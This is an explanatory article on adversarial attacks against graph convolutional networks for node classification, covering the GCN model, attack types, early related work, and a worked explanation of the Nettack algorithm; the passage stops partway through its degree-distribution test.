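# Adversarial robustness of graph convolutional networks for node classification

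## How a graph convolutional network classifies nodes, and what an attacker can change

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that assigns a class to each node of a graph by combining the node's own data with the data of the nodes linked to it. Typical uses are sorting papers in a citation network by topic, finding the role of a protein in an interaction network and predicting customer types in an online shop. Because each prediction also depends on neighbouring nodes, an attacker who adds a false link or edits one node's data can change the class the model gives to another node. The adversarial robustness of a GCN is the extent to which its predictions stay correct under such attacks.

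### The graph and the model

Cora, a citation network of 2,708 computer science papers, is the usual first example. Each paper is a node, and each citation is an edge. A paper has 1,433 binary features, one for each word in a fixed dictionary, set to 1 if the paper contains the word. Its class is one of seven research fields, such as reinforcement learning or genetic algorithms.

A graph whose nodes carry features is an attributed graph, written G = (A, X). For N nodes with D features each, A is the N × N adjacency matrix, where Aᵤᵥ is 1 if nodes u and v share an edge and 0 otherwise. X is the N × D feature matrix, with one row per node. Node classification means predicting the class of every node when only some nodes have labels.

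The standard GCN is the one that Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). They ignore the direction of citations, so A is symmetric. One layer of the network computes

H′ = σ(Â H W)

H is a matrix with one row of numbers per node, and in the first layer it is X. W is a matrix of weights learned in training and shared by all nodes. Multiplying H by W turns each row of H into a new, usually shorter row. σ is an activation function, here the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without Â, the model would be an ordinary neural network that handles each paper separately.

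The matrix Â encodes the graph's links. Every node first gets a self-loop, so that it counts as its own neighbour, and dᵤ is the number of links at node u, including the self-loop. Then Âᵤᵥ = 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) if u and v share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Each row of ÂH is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of H for a node and its neighbours. For example, a paper with three citation links has d = 4, so its own row gets weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has d = 2 and gets 1/√8, about 0.35, while a much-cited neighbour with d = 100 gets 0.05. The link to the obscure paper counts about seven times as much as the link to the famous one, which matters when an attacker can choose the links.

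The network adds self-loops before normalisation to keep the computation numerically stable. Kipf and Welling first derived a version that adds them afterwards, but its matrix has eigenvalues up to 2, so values can grow too large when layers are stacked. That version was also less accurate on Cora, at 79.2% against 81.5%.

After one layer, a paper's row depends on the papers it is linked to. The second layer mixes these rows, which already contain their own neighbours' features, so the final prediction depends on features up to two links away. Edges slightly further away also affect the prediction. If a paper two links from the target gains a citation, its degree d rises and its weight in the sum falls, even though the newly linked paper's words do not enter the target's prediction.

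The full two-layer model is

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾)

The softmax turns each node's scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and Z(v, c) is the probability that the model gives to class c for node v. Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ ln Z(v, cᵥ)

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes only and cᵥ is the known class of v. A labelled paper whose true class gets probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one whose true class gets 0.1 adds 2.3. The model is small. With the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used, it has about 23,000 weights on Cora. Depth did not help much either: in their tests two or three layers did best.

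### Why a few labels are enough

Kipf and Welling trained their GCN on 20 labelled papers per class. That is 140 papers on Cora, about 5% of the graph, and 60 of the 19,717 papers on PubMed, a citation network with three classes. The GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, 70.3% on the Citeseer citation network and 79.0% on PubMed. The same kind of network without the graph reached 55.1%, 46.5% and 71.4%. More labels would have raised accuracy less than the graph did. When *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) trained a GCN with 1,208 labels on Cora, accuracy rose only to 86.4%.

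Part of the explanation is that learning is transductive, meaning the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and edges but not their labels. The loss covers only the 140 labelled papers, but it depends on the words of every paper within two links of them. A word that appears in none of the labelled papers can therefore still get a useful weight if it appears in a paper linked to one. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) describes this as mixing the features of unlabelled nodes with those of nearby labelled ones, and separates the effect of mixing from that of depth by comparing networks with and without the graph. Adding a second layer raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, while a network that used the graph reached 70.8% with one layer and 79.8% with two.

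Mixing helps here because linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. It would be harmful if neighbours had nothing in common. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl et al., 2026) defines a node's homophily as the fraction of its neighbours that have its class. The mean is 0.83 on Cora, 0.79 on PubMed and 0.71 on Citeseer. A short abstract with few distinctive words is hard to classify by itself, but if four out of five linked papers come from the same field, the sum over the neighbourhood usually indicates the right class.

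GCNs do not strictly need homophily. Jami and colleagues cite work in which GCNs did well on heterophilous graphs, where linked nodes mostly differ in class, because performance depends on how classes are distributed around a node. But they also found that, with the model held fixed, accuracy varied with the average homophily of the nodes in the test set, which accounted for between 2% and 29% of the variance across random splits.

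*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) suggests that a GCN might be harder to fool because each prediction relies on many nodes jointly rather than on a single node, or easier to fool because one manipulated node might spoil the predictions for many others.

### What an attacker can change

Zügner and colleagues also established much of the vocabulary when they presented Nettack, the first attack on this kind of model. A structure attack adds or removes edges, which changes A. A feature attack changes entries of X, for instance by inserting a word into an abstract. An attacker may do both.

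The timing of an attack matters more for graph convolutional networks than for image classifiers. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, and the model's weights stay the same. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered version. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic for transductive learning, because the operator trains the model on the same graph that contains the nodes to be classified. Poisoning is also harder, because the attacker has to anticipate how each change will affect training.

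Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Targeted attacks also differ in which nodes the attacker can alter. Suppose a fraudster wants a shop's model to misclassify one seller account. In a direct attack, he controls that account and alters its links or features. In an influencer attack, he can alter only other accounts that he has hijacked, which can work because the prediction depends on nodes up to two links away. Influencer attacks have no counterpart in evasion attacks on ordinary classifiers, where an attacker can change the prediction for an item only by changing the item itself.

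What the attacker knows is the last choice. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, use the terms that are now common:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights and the labels.
- Gray-box: the attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights, and trains a stand-in, called a surrogate model, to attack in place of the real one.
- Black-box: the attacker has neither weights nor labels.

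An attacker may also know only part of the graph, and Zügner and colleagues tested attackers who saw only the part around the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence the operator has installed and designs the attack to defeat it.

All of these attackers work under a budget Δ, the largest number of changes they may make. If A′ and X′ are the altered matrices, the condition is

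Σ |Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| + Σ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ

The first sum runs over all nodes u and features i. The second runs over all pairs of nodes with u < v, so that an undirected edge counts once even though it fills two cells of the matrix. Every flip counts as 1, whether it changes a word or a citation. This is convenient but somewhat crude, because two added links change a paper with three citations far more than one with a hundred.

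Even a small budget of changes gives an attacker many options. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers and 3.9 million word entries, so there are some 7.5 million possible single changes and roughly 28 trillion pairs of changes. Trying them all is impractical at scale, so researchers either search for a damaging set, as Nettack does, or look for a certificate, which is a proof that no set of changes within the budget can alter a given prediction.

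### The classification margin

Papers in this field measure how close a prediction is to flipping with the classification margin. This is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

To keep the arithmetic short, this made-up example with three classes uses a single round of mixing and no ReLU. The target is a theory paper with three links, and each of its neighbours also has three, so every d is 4 and every weight is 0.25. The attacker then adds one link between the target and a neural networks paper that had no links. The target's d becomes 5 and the new neighbour's becomes 2, which gives the weights in the last column.

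| Paper | Theory | Neural networks | Genetic algorithms | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Added neighbour | 0 | 2 | 0 | none | 0.32 |
| **Target's score before** | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | | |
| **Target's score after** | 1.09 | 1.28 | 0.22 | | |

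The margin before the attack is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50. Afterwards it is 1.09 − 1.28 = −0.19, and the model classifies the paper as neural networks. The score for genetic algorithms doesn't affect the margin, which uses only the highest-scoring wrong class. This is a direct, targeted structure attack with Δ = 1. It is also an evasion attack, because the model's weights did not change. The false neighbour has more weight than any genuine one because it has no other links.

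Some authors compute the margin from the softmax probabilities instead, which here gives 0.20 before and −0.08 after. The sign is always the same on both scales, but the sizes can't be compared between papers that use different ones.

### The test graphs

Most experiments use the same few graphs. The figures below for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed come from Kipf and Welling. Those for Cora-ML and PolBlogs come from Zügner and colleagues, who kept only the largest connected component of each graph. Those for ogbn-arxiv come from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger datasets. Average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

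| Graph | Nodes are | Nodes | Edges | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 |
| Cora-ML | papers | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | papers | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | papers | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 |
| PolBlogs | political blogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | papers | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.8 |

Apart from ogbn-arxiv, the citation graphs are small and sparse. A typical paper in them has so few links that one false link is a sizeable share of its neighbourhood. Researchers still use these graphs; the 2026 benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, for example, runs on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, along with two heterophilous graphs and a large one. According to *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (2026), ogbn-arxiv represents each paper by 128 numbers, the average of the embeddings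 of the words in its title and abstract. An attacker cannot flip these one at a time like binary word features, so counting feature changes means little there. The homophily of ogbn-arxiv is moderate, with about 70% of edges joining papers of the same class, according to *GraphIP-Bench* (2026).

Papers report different statistics for the same dataset. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* rechecked the adjacency matrices, removed self-loops and counted 5,278 edges for Cora, 4,552 for Citeseer and 44,324 for PubMed. Jami and colleagues list 10,556, 9,104 and 88,648, exactly twice as many, as counting each edge in both directions would give. *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives an average degree of 3.88 for Cora, but its edge count implies 4.01. Robustness papers often keep only the graph's largest connected component, but their counts still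 differ. For Citeseer, *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) reports 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, while Zügner and colleagues report the same number of nodes but 3,757 edges. Their results tables also label Cora-ML as "Cora".

The contents also have faults. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* found 32 duplicated papers in Cora and 161 in Citeseer, and 15 Citeseer nodes with no words. More seriously, 42% of Cora's papers and at least 62% of Citeseer's contain the name of their own class in the text used to build their features. An attacker allowed to flip words has obvious targets in these graphs, and results for feature attacks may not carry over to data where the text doesn't name the class.

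Many papers on structure attacks set the budget as a percentage of the graph's edges, so the number of changes allowed depends on how edges are counted. Five per cent of Cora's edges is about 264 changes if each edge counts once and about 528 if it counts twice.

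## Before 2018: why the robustness of these models went unstudied

Kipf and Welling released the GCN as a preprint in September 2016 and presented it at ICLR in 2017. Zügner and colleagues released Nettack in May 2018, about twenty months after that preprint. The delay isn't unusually long. Deep networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, and the paper that exposed their weakness to tiny changes in the input appeared in December 2013.

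The delay is still a little surprising, because people had been faking links for profit long before 2016. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani, 2013) describes how spammers reacted when search engines began to rank pages by their incoming links. They posted comments on unrelated blogs with links back to their own sites, or built link farms to make a site look important. Buying followers on a social network, an example from Zügner and colleagues' slides on Nettack, works in much the same way. Researchers also had well-developed methods for attacking classifiers, but those methods treated each data point separately and did not carry over easily to graphs.

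### Attacks on separate data points

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes such inputs as "indistinguishable from the regular examples". It suggests that a network can do well on new data and still fail on these inputs because they are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though one lies close to nearly every test case.

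*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the simpler explanation that neural networks behave too much like linear models. A linear model gives an input x the score Σ wᵢxᵢ. If an attacker moves every xᵢ by a small amount ε in the direction of the sign of wᵢ, the score rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|. For an image with 784 pixels and weights of average size 0.1, moving each pixel by 0.01 changes the score by 0.78, though nobody would see the difference in the image. For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so the attack takes very little computation.

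Poisoning was also an established subject. Battista Biggio and colleagues poisoned support vector machines in 2012, and Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu extended the idea to logistic regression and other simple models in 2015. A poisoned training point can change the prediction for a different point, because the model uses the same weights for both. But the data points in these studies had no links to one another. The nearest exception Zügner and colleagues found was an attack on a model that learns several related tasks, and the points within each task were still independent.

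*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Nadji and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between local and global features, which helps explain why the robustness of these models went unstudied. A local feature depends on only one object, like the words of an email or the contents of a PDF file, so whoever edits the object controls the feature. A global feature depends on all the objects in the data. An attacker who sees only part of a graph can't reliably compute a global feature, let alone set it to a chosen value. Research on adversarial attacks had mostly studied spam, malware and images, which all have local features.

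### Three technical obstacles

Zügner and colleagues give three reasons why the existing methods didn't fit graphs. The first is that the data are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a citation can only be added or removed whole.

In the earlier worked example, the theory paper's margin fell from 0.50 to −0.19 when the attacker linked it to a neural networks paper with no other links. An attacker estimating this change from the gradient would treat the link as a number that can take any value from 0 to 1. At 0 the margin falls at a rate of 1.06 per unit, so the estimate for a full link is 0.50 − 1.06 = −0.56. This overstates the damage because a full link also raises the degree of both papers, which reduces the link's weight. The attacker could instead choose a second candidate, a neural networks paper that already has four links and scores 4 for its class.

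| New neighbour | Margin estimated from the gradient | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| No other links, score 2 | −0.56 | −0.19 |
| Four other links, score 4 | −0.46 | −0.28 |

An attacker following the gradient would pick the first paper, although the second would have done more damage. Gradients are less reliable for edges than for pixels, but they are still a usable guide. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) used them to choose edges in one of the attacks in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*.

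The second obstacle was that nobody had defined an unnoticeable change to a graph. With an image, a researcher can cap the change per pixel and then look at the result. A graph with thousands of nodes is too large to check by eye, and its smallest change is a whole edge. The budget Δ limits how many changes an attacker makes, but not how odd they look. The first two groups to attack these models defined unnoticeable changes differently. Zügner and colleagues combined the budget with statistical tests, which the next section explains. Dai and colleagues let the attacker change only a few edges, and only between nodes that were already close together, reasoning that befriending someone with no friends in common looks suspicious.

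The third obstacle comes from transductive learning, because the attacker needs changes that still work after the operator trains on the altered graph. Let v be the target node and c₀ its class before the attack. The attacker looks for the altered graph (A′, X′) within the budget that maximises

max over c ≠ c₀ of [ln Z\*(v, c) − ln Z\*(v, c₀)]

where Z\* is the output of a GCN with weights θ\* = argmin L(θ; A′, X′). The bracket is positive when some other class has become more probable than c₀. The difficulty is in θ\*, because every candidate graph has its own trained weights. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Cora allows some 7.5 million single changes, and testing each one by retraining would take about 87 days even if training took only a second. An attacker can't skip the retraining safely either, since it sometimes restores the original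 prediction.

Earlier work on poisoning had an easier problem because it targeted models such as support vector machines and logistic regression. Training these models is a convex problem with no false optima to get stuck in, so an attacker can calculate how the solution moves when the data change. This is harder for a GCN because its training problem is not convex.

These obstacles made a good attack hard to design, but they don't fully explain why nobody published even a crude one. With the weights held fixed, anyone with a trained GCN could have taken one Cora paper, tried adding or removing its link to each of the other 2,707 papers, and kept the change that lowered the margin most. On a model this small, that takes minutes at most. The more likely reason is that the GCN was new and people were still finding out what it could do.

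### Would neighbours steady a prediction or spread an error?

Before the first attacks, it was unclear whether relying on neighbouring nodes would make a GCN harder or easier to fool. In their slides, Zügner and colleagues call the spread of errors through the graph "cascading failures".

The GCN's formula partly supports both expectations. In the worked example, the false neighbour had a weight of 0.32. If the target had had 99 genuine links instead of three, that weight would have been 0.07, so a well-connected paper gets some protection from its neighbours. A typical Cora paper, with about four links, gets little. A well-connected paper can also affect many others, but if the model's weights are fixed, its words reach only papers within two links. Retraining removes that limit because an altered graph can change the model's weights, which affect every node.

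There was already some experimental evidence from a different model. Torkamani and Lowd (2013) published a paper at the ICML conference, under the same title as Torkamani's longer report, on collective classification. This is the older name for labelling linked objects together. Their model was an associative Markov network, which gives a score to each possible labelling of the whole graph and predicts the labelling with the highest score:

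score(y) = Σ w(yᵢ)·xᵢ + Σ b(yᵢ)

The first sum runs over all nodes and measures how well the features xᵢ of node i fit its label yᵢ. The second adds a bonus b ≥ 0 for each edge whose two nodes have the same label, which builds homophily into the model. Nodes influence each other through their labels, so a wrong label can push a neighbour towards the same mistake, and the mistake can keep spreading from neighbour to neighbour beyond two links.

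Torkamani tested this model on political blogs, Reuters news articles and small artificial graphs. The attacker knew the model's weights and could flip binary features in the test data, up to 25% of the number of features present. Under weak attacks, the Markov network beat a support vector machine that ignored links but was trained to resist feature changes. As the attack grew stronger, the network's error on the blogs rose abruptly, and it became less accurate than an ordinary support vector machine, because enough blogs had wrong labels to make the links misleading. Flipping the same number of features at random had little effect.

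Torkamani concluded that classifiers that use links are "potentially more vulnerable" than those that don't. The evidence was fairly weak, because the jump on the blogs came from one or two of eight test splits, although he saw a smoother version on the other data. Still, it suggests that both expectations could be right for the same model, because neighbours may help until too many of them are wrong.

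Torkamani and Lowd's main purpose was defence. They trained the network to keep the true labelling ahead of every alternative even after the worst D feature flips. This is another bilevel problem, but they rewrote the attacker's part as a linear program and merged it with training into a single convex problem that a standard solver can handle. With two classes, the solution is exact. Training against an attacker with a 20% budget raised the error on unaltered data by less than 1% for the artificial graphs and Reuters, and slightly lowered it for the blogs.

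In 2013 there was already a classifier for linked nodes with features, a worst-case attacker with a budget, and a working defence, but no attack on the links. In this model an edge makes two labels more likely to agree without favouring either class, and the method can't handle such a variable. Torkamani called changes to edges an important subject for future work and expected the problem to be non-convex. The attacks also came after training, on separate test data, so the problem of retraining never arose.

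### Attacks and noise in graph clustering

Chen and colleagues attacked Pleiades, a commercial system that looks for infected computers by the domain names they request, by changing edges in its graph. Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until one leads to its controller, so most of its requests are for domains that don't exist. Pleiades builds a graph that links each computer to the non-existent domains it requested, groups domains requested by the same computers, and checks whether each group resembles the output of known malware.

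Chen and colleagues attacked the grouping step in two ways. In the first, the malware requests one decoy domain for every real one, from the same computers, so the decoys have the same links as the real domains and end up in the same groups. In the second, infected computers share fewer domains, so the group splits into pieces that are hard to tell from noise. On traffic from a telecommunications company with about 262,000 computers a day, an attacker who knew only about their own infected machines could make 84% of the groups too noisy to use, and could evade grouping altogether 75% of the time. Simple changes to the system's settings cut these figures to 0.2% and 25%.

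"Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering" also measured how noticeable its attack was. It ranked all computers by the number of non-existent domains they requested, and found that an infected computer hardly moved up the ranking during the attack. But the attack targeted clustering, which uses no labels, and the nodes had no features that the grouping step could use. The attacker also did not search for the few most damaging edges. The basic decoy attack doubles the number of links he controls.

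*Robust Spectral Clustering for Noisy Data* (Bojchevski, Matkovic and Günnemann, KDD, August 2017) covers corrupted edges but not deliberate attacks. Spectral clustering represents each node of a similarity graph as a short vector close to those of its neighbors, then groups the vectors. A few wrong edges can merge groups that should be separate. The paper's method assumes that the observed graph is the sum of a clean graph and a small number of corrupted edges. It computes the vectors, removes the edges whose ends lie furthest apart, and repeats with the cleaner graph, up to a limit on removals. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points over standard spectral clustering. The assumption that errors are rare and accidental is reasonable for noisy measurements, but less safe when an attacker chooses edges for the damage they do.

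Günnemann co-authored Nettack in 2018, so at least one group interested in robust graph methods moved directly from studying noise to studying adversarial attacks.

### Was Nettack the first?

Zügner and colleagues describe their paper as "the first study of adversarial attacks on attributed graphs", and add that it focuses on models that use graph convolutions. Without that restriction, the claim is too broad. Torkamani and Lowd had studied blogs with links and word features, and their attacker chose the worst changes within a budget, which is an adversarial attack on an attributed graph by any ordinary reading. Zügner and colleagues cite this work. They also cite Chen and colleagues, whose work they describe as measuring the effect of injected noise, which understates it because the noise was a deliberate attack.

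With its second half included, the claim holds narrowly. The Nettack preprint dates from May 2018 and that of Dai and colleagues from June, but Dai and colleagues presented first, at ICML in July, and Nettack followed at KDD in August. A few weeks is too short for either paper to have grown out of the other, so the two groups probably had the idea at about the same time. The safest version of the claim appears later in the Nettack paper, where Zügner and colleagues say that nobody before them had studied poisoning attacks on neural networks for attributed graphs. It is safer because Dai and colleagues changed only edges, and only after training.

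Other papers followed quickly. Sun, Dou and colleagues released the first version of their survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, by the end of 2018, and in a later version they counted more than a hundred papers in three years.

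## 2018: how Nettack finds the changes that flip a prediction

Nettack attacks one node at a time. Given a graph, a target node v and a budget Δ, it produces an altered graph on which a GCN should misclassify v, even if the operator trains the GCN on that graph. Zügner and colleagues avoided solving the bilevel problem directly by replacing the GCN with a simpler model, whose response to any single change they could calculate exactly, and choosing the changes one at a time.

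### The full problem

In the bilevel problem, the attacker looks for the allowed graph (A′, X′) that maximizes how much the log-probability of the target node's most likely other class exceeds that of its original class c₀, under a GCN retrained on that graph. The attacker can set c₀ to either the node's true class or the class the model predicted on the original graph.

The attacker's changes are limited both by a budget and by which nodes the attacker controls. Zügner and colleagues call the set of controlled nodes 𝒜. The attacker can change a node's features only if the node is in 𝒜, and can add or remove an edge only if at least one of its ends is in 𝒜. This set contains only the target in a direct attack and only other nodes in an influencer attack. Requiring control of only one end is realistic for citations, since anyone can cite a paper without asking its authors, but less realistic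 for a social network where both people must accept a friendship.

The objective also rewards a large lead for the wrong class, even though any positive lead is enough for a misclassification. A large lead is useful because training starts from random weights, so the lead varies slightly between runs on the same graph. A target that is barely misclassified after one run may be classified correctly after the next.

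### A GCN without the ReLU

The two-layer GCN computes softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾). The ReLU is the awkward part, because it prevents the two rounds of mixing from merging into one. Zügner and colleagues simply drop it:

softmax(Â Â X W⁽⁰⁾ W⁽¹⁾) = softmax(Â² X W)

The product of the two weight matrices is a matrix W, with one row per word and one column per class. On Cora, W has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 entries. The entry W(i, c) is the amount that word i adds to the score for class c, and paper u's own score s(u, c) is the sum of these amounts over the words it contains.

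All the information about links is now in Â². Let r(u) be the entry of Â² in the target's row and the column of node u. This is the weight of node u in the target's prediction, and it is zero for any node more than two links away. The target's score for class c is then

Σ r(u) s(u, c)

where the sum runs over all nodes u. The softmax drops out as well. It divides the scores of all classes for a node by the same number, so this number cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. The attacker's objective is therefore exactly the negative of the surrogate's classification margin, measured on the scores before the softmax. Zügner and colleagues call it the surrogate loss and maximise it. Minimising the margin is the same thing, and the numbers below are margins.

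The attacker trains W once, on the original graph, and keeps it fixed throughout the attack, as Zügner and colleagues state in a short 2019 version of the paper. Fixing W removes the inner half of the bilevel problem, but the search then does not account for retraining. In effect, Nettack computes an evasion attack on a linear model and relies on it to work as a poisoning attack on a nonlinear one.

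Tests on retrained GCNs showed that Nettack's changes usually still work, probably because retraining leaves the weights close to their old values. The target has no label, so its prediction is not part of the training loss, and a handful of changed links around it affect the loss only through any labelled papers nearby. This argument is weaker for an attack on the whole graph, where hundreds of changes can shift the weights a good deal.

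The surrogate also makes the attack gray-box, and the attacker never has to query the operator's model.

### One change at a time

A direct attack on a Cora paper has 2,707 possible edge changes and 1,433 possible word changes, or 4,140 in total. There are about 7 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose six of them, so Nettack uses a greedy search:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph to get W.
2. List the edge and word changes that the attacker may make.
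3. Calculate the surrogate's margin after each of these changes separately.
4. Make the change that gives the lowest margin.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after Δ changes.

With six changes, the search scores about 25,000 candidates. Once the margin turns negative, the search uses the rest of the budget to push it further down. This gives the attack some protection when the operator of the real model retrains it on the changed graph.

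A greedy search may miss the best set of changes, because two changes that achieve little separately may do a lot of damage together. But it recalculates every score after each change, so it picks up some of these interactions.

### The effect of one edge

Step 3 needs the target's new weights r(u) for thousands of candidate edges. Recomputing Â² for each one would be slow, but very little of it changes. Multiplying out the square gives

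r(u) = [Σ 1/dₖ] / √(dᵥdᵤ)

where the sum runs over every node k that is a neighbour of both v and u, counting each node as its own neighbour. Two papers thus share more weight if they have many neighbours in common, and if those neighbours have few other links.

Adding or removing an edge between nodes m and n changes only two degrees, dₘ and dₙ, each by one. In the sum, only the terms for k = m and k = n can change. The attacker subtracts the old values of these terms, adds the new ones, and divides by the new square root. This takes the same few operations for a graph of any size. Zügner and colleagues prove the rule in a longer form that treats self-loops separately.

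The result is exact for the surrogate, whereas a gradient would give only an estimate. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true change in the surrogate loss, some gradients had the wrong sign. The result is not necessarily exact for the GCN, though, because the GCN still has its ReLU.

### A worked example

This example uses a graph of four nodes with two edges, 0–1 and 2–3. There are two classes, A and B. Based on their words alone, nodes 0 and 1 each give class A a lead of 1 over class B, and nodes 2 and 3 each give class A a lead of −1. The target is node 0, whose true class is A. The attack is direct and changes only edges, with Δ = 2. The example leaves out the tests of whether changes are unnoticeable, which come later.

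With self-loops, every node starts with d = 2. The table gives the target's weights r(u), which are its row of Â², and the resulting margin. The margins are calculated from the unrounded weights.

| Graph | Node 0 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Add 0–2 | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.371 |
| Add 0–2, then add 0–3 | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.090 |
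| Add 0–2, then delete 0–1 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.340 | 0.167 | −0.090 |

In the first round, the attacker has three options. Adding edge 0–2 lowers node 0's margin to 0.371, and so does adding 0–3, because nodes 2 and 3 are in identical positions. Deleting 0–1 leaves the margin at 1.000, because node 0 then depends only on itself, with weight 1. Suppose the attacker breaks the tie by choosing 0–2.

The new weight of node 3 illustrates the update rule. Nodes 0 and 3 had no common neighbour before, but now they share node 2, which has d = 3 after gaining a link, so the sum rises from 0 to 1/3. Node 0 also has d = 3, and node 3 still has d = 2. The new weight is therefore (1/3)/√(3 × 2), or 0.136, and node 3 shifts the target's prediction towards class B even though the attacker never linked the two nodes.

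In the second round, adding edge 0–3 would lower the margin to 0.090, which would not change the prediction. Deleting edge 0–1 lowers it to −0.090, so the surrogate now classifies node 0 as B. The deletion removes the target's only supporting neighbour. It also reduces the target's degree, which raises the weight of node 2 from 0.222 to 0.340.

The same deletion gained nothing in the first round and 0.461 in the second. An attacker who scored every change only at the start and made the best two would have added edges 0–2 and 0–3 and failed to flip the prediction.

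An influencer attack does less damage here. If the attacker controls only node 1, the best first change is to link node 1 to node 2 or node 3, which lowers node 0's margin to 0.621. Linking node 1 to both lowers the margin to 0.436, which is still positive, so node 0 stays in class A.

### The effect of one word

Words are easier to handle than edges, because the surrogate is linear in X. Let c be the wrong class with the highest score at the moment. Adding word i to node u lowers the target's margin by

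r(u) · [W(i, c) − W(i, c₀)]

Removing a word has the opposite effect of adding it. This expression is the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the entry Xᵤᵢ, so Nettack uses gradients for features. For a linear function, the gradient gives the exact effect of changing an entry from 0 to 1.

The formula lets the attacker choose the node and the word separately. The best word is the one whose weight most favours the wrong class over the old one, and the best node is the one with the most weight in the target's prediction. In the original graph of the worked example, nodes 0 and 1 both have weight 0.5. If a word favours class B over class A by 0.6, inserting it into node 1 lowers the target's margin by 0.3, the same as inserting it into the target. After the attacker adds the edge 0–2, inserting the word lowers the margin by 0.23 in the target, 0.20 in node 1 and 0.08 in node 3.

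Holding the wrong class c fixed introduces a small error. If a word change raises another wrong class above c, the true margin falls further than the formula predicts. The score can therefore underestimate the effect of a word change but never overestimate it.

After scoring both kinds of change, the attacker makes the best edge change or the best word change, whichever gives the lower margin. An edge often lowers the margin more because it brings in all of a neighbour's words and some influence from that neighbour's own neighbours.

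### The cost of the search

Zügner and colleagues give the running time of the search as

O(Δ · |𝒜| · (N · t + D))

Here |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes in the graph, D the number of features, and t the number of nodes within two links of the target. In each of Δ rounds, each attacker node has up to N possible edges, and scoring each one requires updating up to t weights. Each attacker node also has up to D possible feature changes, each scored in constant time, which adds the D term.

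If 40 papers lie within two links of a Cora paper, one round of a direct attack takes about 108,000 weight updates and 1,433 word scores, which is very little work for a computer. Retraining a GCN for each of the 4,140 candidate changes instead, at one second each, would take 69 minutes per round.

The factor N is a bigger problem on large graphs. The ogbn-arxiv graph has 169,343 papers, so attacking a target with 1,000 papers within two links would take about 170 million weight updates per round for each attacker node. The updates are independent, so several processors can share them, but the total still grows with the size of the graph.

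### Keeping the degrees plausible

To keep the changes unnoticeable, Zügner and colleagues restrict the candidates in step 2 with two tests, one for edges and one for words.

Nettack tests an edge change by its effect on the degree distribution, the share of nodes with each number of links. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, where the share of nodes with d links is proportional to d^−α, so most nodes have few links and a small number have very many. An edge change passes if the altered graph's degrees still fit the same power law as the original's.

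The calculation needs only two numbers from each graph: n, the number of nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d₀, and R, the sum of ln d over those nodes. Degrees here do not include self-loops. The exponent is approximately

α ≈ 1 + n / [R − n ln(d₀ − ½)]

which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman derived in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). The log-likelihood, which measures how well the power law fits the degrees, is

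l = n ln α + n α ln d₀ − (α + 1) R

The test statistic then compares two separate power laws with a single one:

Λ = 2 [l(original) + l(altered) − l(both)]

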